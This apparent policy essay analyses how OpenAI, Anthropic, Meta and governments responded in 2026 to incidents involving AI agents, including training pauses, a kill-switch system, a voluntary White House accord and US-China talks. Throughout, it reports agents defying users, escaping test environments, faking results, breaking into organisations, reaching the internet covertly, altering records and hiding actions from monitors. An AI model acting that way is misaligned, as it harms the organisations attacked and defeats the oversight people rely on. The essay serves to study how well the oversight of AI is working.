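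The July incident was one of several. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents make the problem harder to deny, but people may also get used to the ones that do little damage.

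### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that promises to stop in response to a warning may therefore abandon that promise before the warning comes.

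After July, both companies held back some of their work.

| Measure | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some work resumed under new controls |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
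| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI never released it | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force in early December |

Smaller training runs and tests continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The hacking was one reason for the pause. OpenAI also cited early evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest danger level in its own cybersecurity policy.

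The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI then set teams of its own agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from their restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate while supposedly isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages. It also built Control Room, a central system that can stop any model in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

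Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier trial review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

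OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, describes unreleased models that are better at science and AI research but harder to control. Staff at the companies were by then discussing whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. By 24 November, neither company had adopted either option as a general policy.

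Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced it on 30 November, saying that the next generation needed higher safety standards than the company had reached and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other staff are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, so at least one company has been willing to delay a major product soon after taking on new shareholders.

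Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. If a company produced a new generation every two months and the full wait were added to each cycle, a 14-day wait would cut its pace by about a fifth and a 60-day wait would cut it by half.

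The rule would matter more in an intelligence explosion because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. With a 14-day wait, at most 26 generations could fit into a year, however fast research became. But Anthropic set the rule for itself and can shorten the wait, just as it removed its earlier pledge. UNN also reports that Anthropic has postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended public releases of new ones.

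Meta's leaders have made mixed statements about AI risk. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In November the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to change course to avoid one.

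### What governments did

The main American response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Federal officials now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, on Trump's order, and not only for systems that far exceed human ability. The accord is one page long, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes its terms as voluntary in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to accept outside audits.

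On 3 December, nine weeks after the accord was signed, officials and the companies set deadlines for some of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. No audit had been published by the time of the meeting.

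Trump has refused to go further. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good" in November, but he added that people have to watch it carefully. Some members of Congress want much more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei now wants federal law to require audits and risk assessments because he thinks voluntary measures cannot bind every company.

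In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. They promised another exchange by the end of November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help a government show that it had not ordered an attack if its AI agents broke into the other country's infrastructure. But the announcement did not specify what would count as an incident or who would answer at each end, questions raised by an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

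Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement included the military understanding, and accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders rather than a session of the new dialogue. Before the summit, a Brookings Institution expert had said that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

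Most of the binding laws predate the break-in. New York finalised its RAISE Act for developers of the most advanced models by April, according to Mondaq, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's powers over AI companies come from its 2024 AI Act. In July the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. These laws may still matter a great deal, but they don't show that governments respond quickly to warnings.

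### How much the responses changed

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. They did not stop all progress at the company, but even if they had, the delay would have been a little over a quarter of the three months in which METR's time horizon has recently doubled. Anthropic's six weeks would be just under half of that period. Both are far smaller than the slowdown of 25 to 50 per cent that Kokotajlo hoped to get from limiting companies' research computing.

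Training without the internet may matter more than the pauses, because it changes how OpenAI builds every later frontier model. The company could reverse this change if rivals gained an advantage from training on the live web. OpenAI also withheld one model it had planned to sell, though it soon sold a successor. The accord and the US-China channel have changed only procedure so far.

New procedures can still help. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents break the rules but let the work continue. In September, a monitor caught the model that reached the chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems. This is good evidence that a company can learn from a warning within a few months. The pauses have ended, as OpenAI always intended, but OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart. Anthropic's original pledge ended in a more worrying way, because the company withdrew it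 before anyone could see whether it would work.

### Why faster change could be different

Companies and governments had time to respond in 2026 because AI was not yet improving fast enough to overtake them. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the unauthorised internet access of 26 May and the alert of 19 July. If AI research ran ten times as fast, developers would make as much progress in those 54 days as they now make in about 18 months. The deadline for the accord's signatories to hire auditors falls 163 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. At ten times the speed, developers would make about four and a half years of today's progress in that time.

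The July agents were also easy to catch in some respects, because they wrote thousands of messages, knocked out a server and put little effort into deceiving people. But they also tried to alter records, which suggests that more capable agents with a reason to hide could leave much less evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

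None of these measures clearly tested whether a company would give up its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work while continuing the rest, and OpenAI kept releasing competitive models. Holding back work would be much harder for a company that believed a six-week delay would let a rival reach superintelligence first, and harder still if the warning were ambiguous, as the signs in May and June were.

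A worse incident might provoke a stronger response. July's agents killed nobody and did most people no harm, so governments unsurprisingly did little more than ask for audits and open a channel. If agents shut down a hospital system or a power grid, voters might demand the limits that Trump now rejects. But once an AI could do that much damage, people would have less time to write and enforce those limits.
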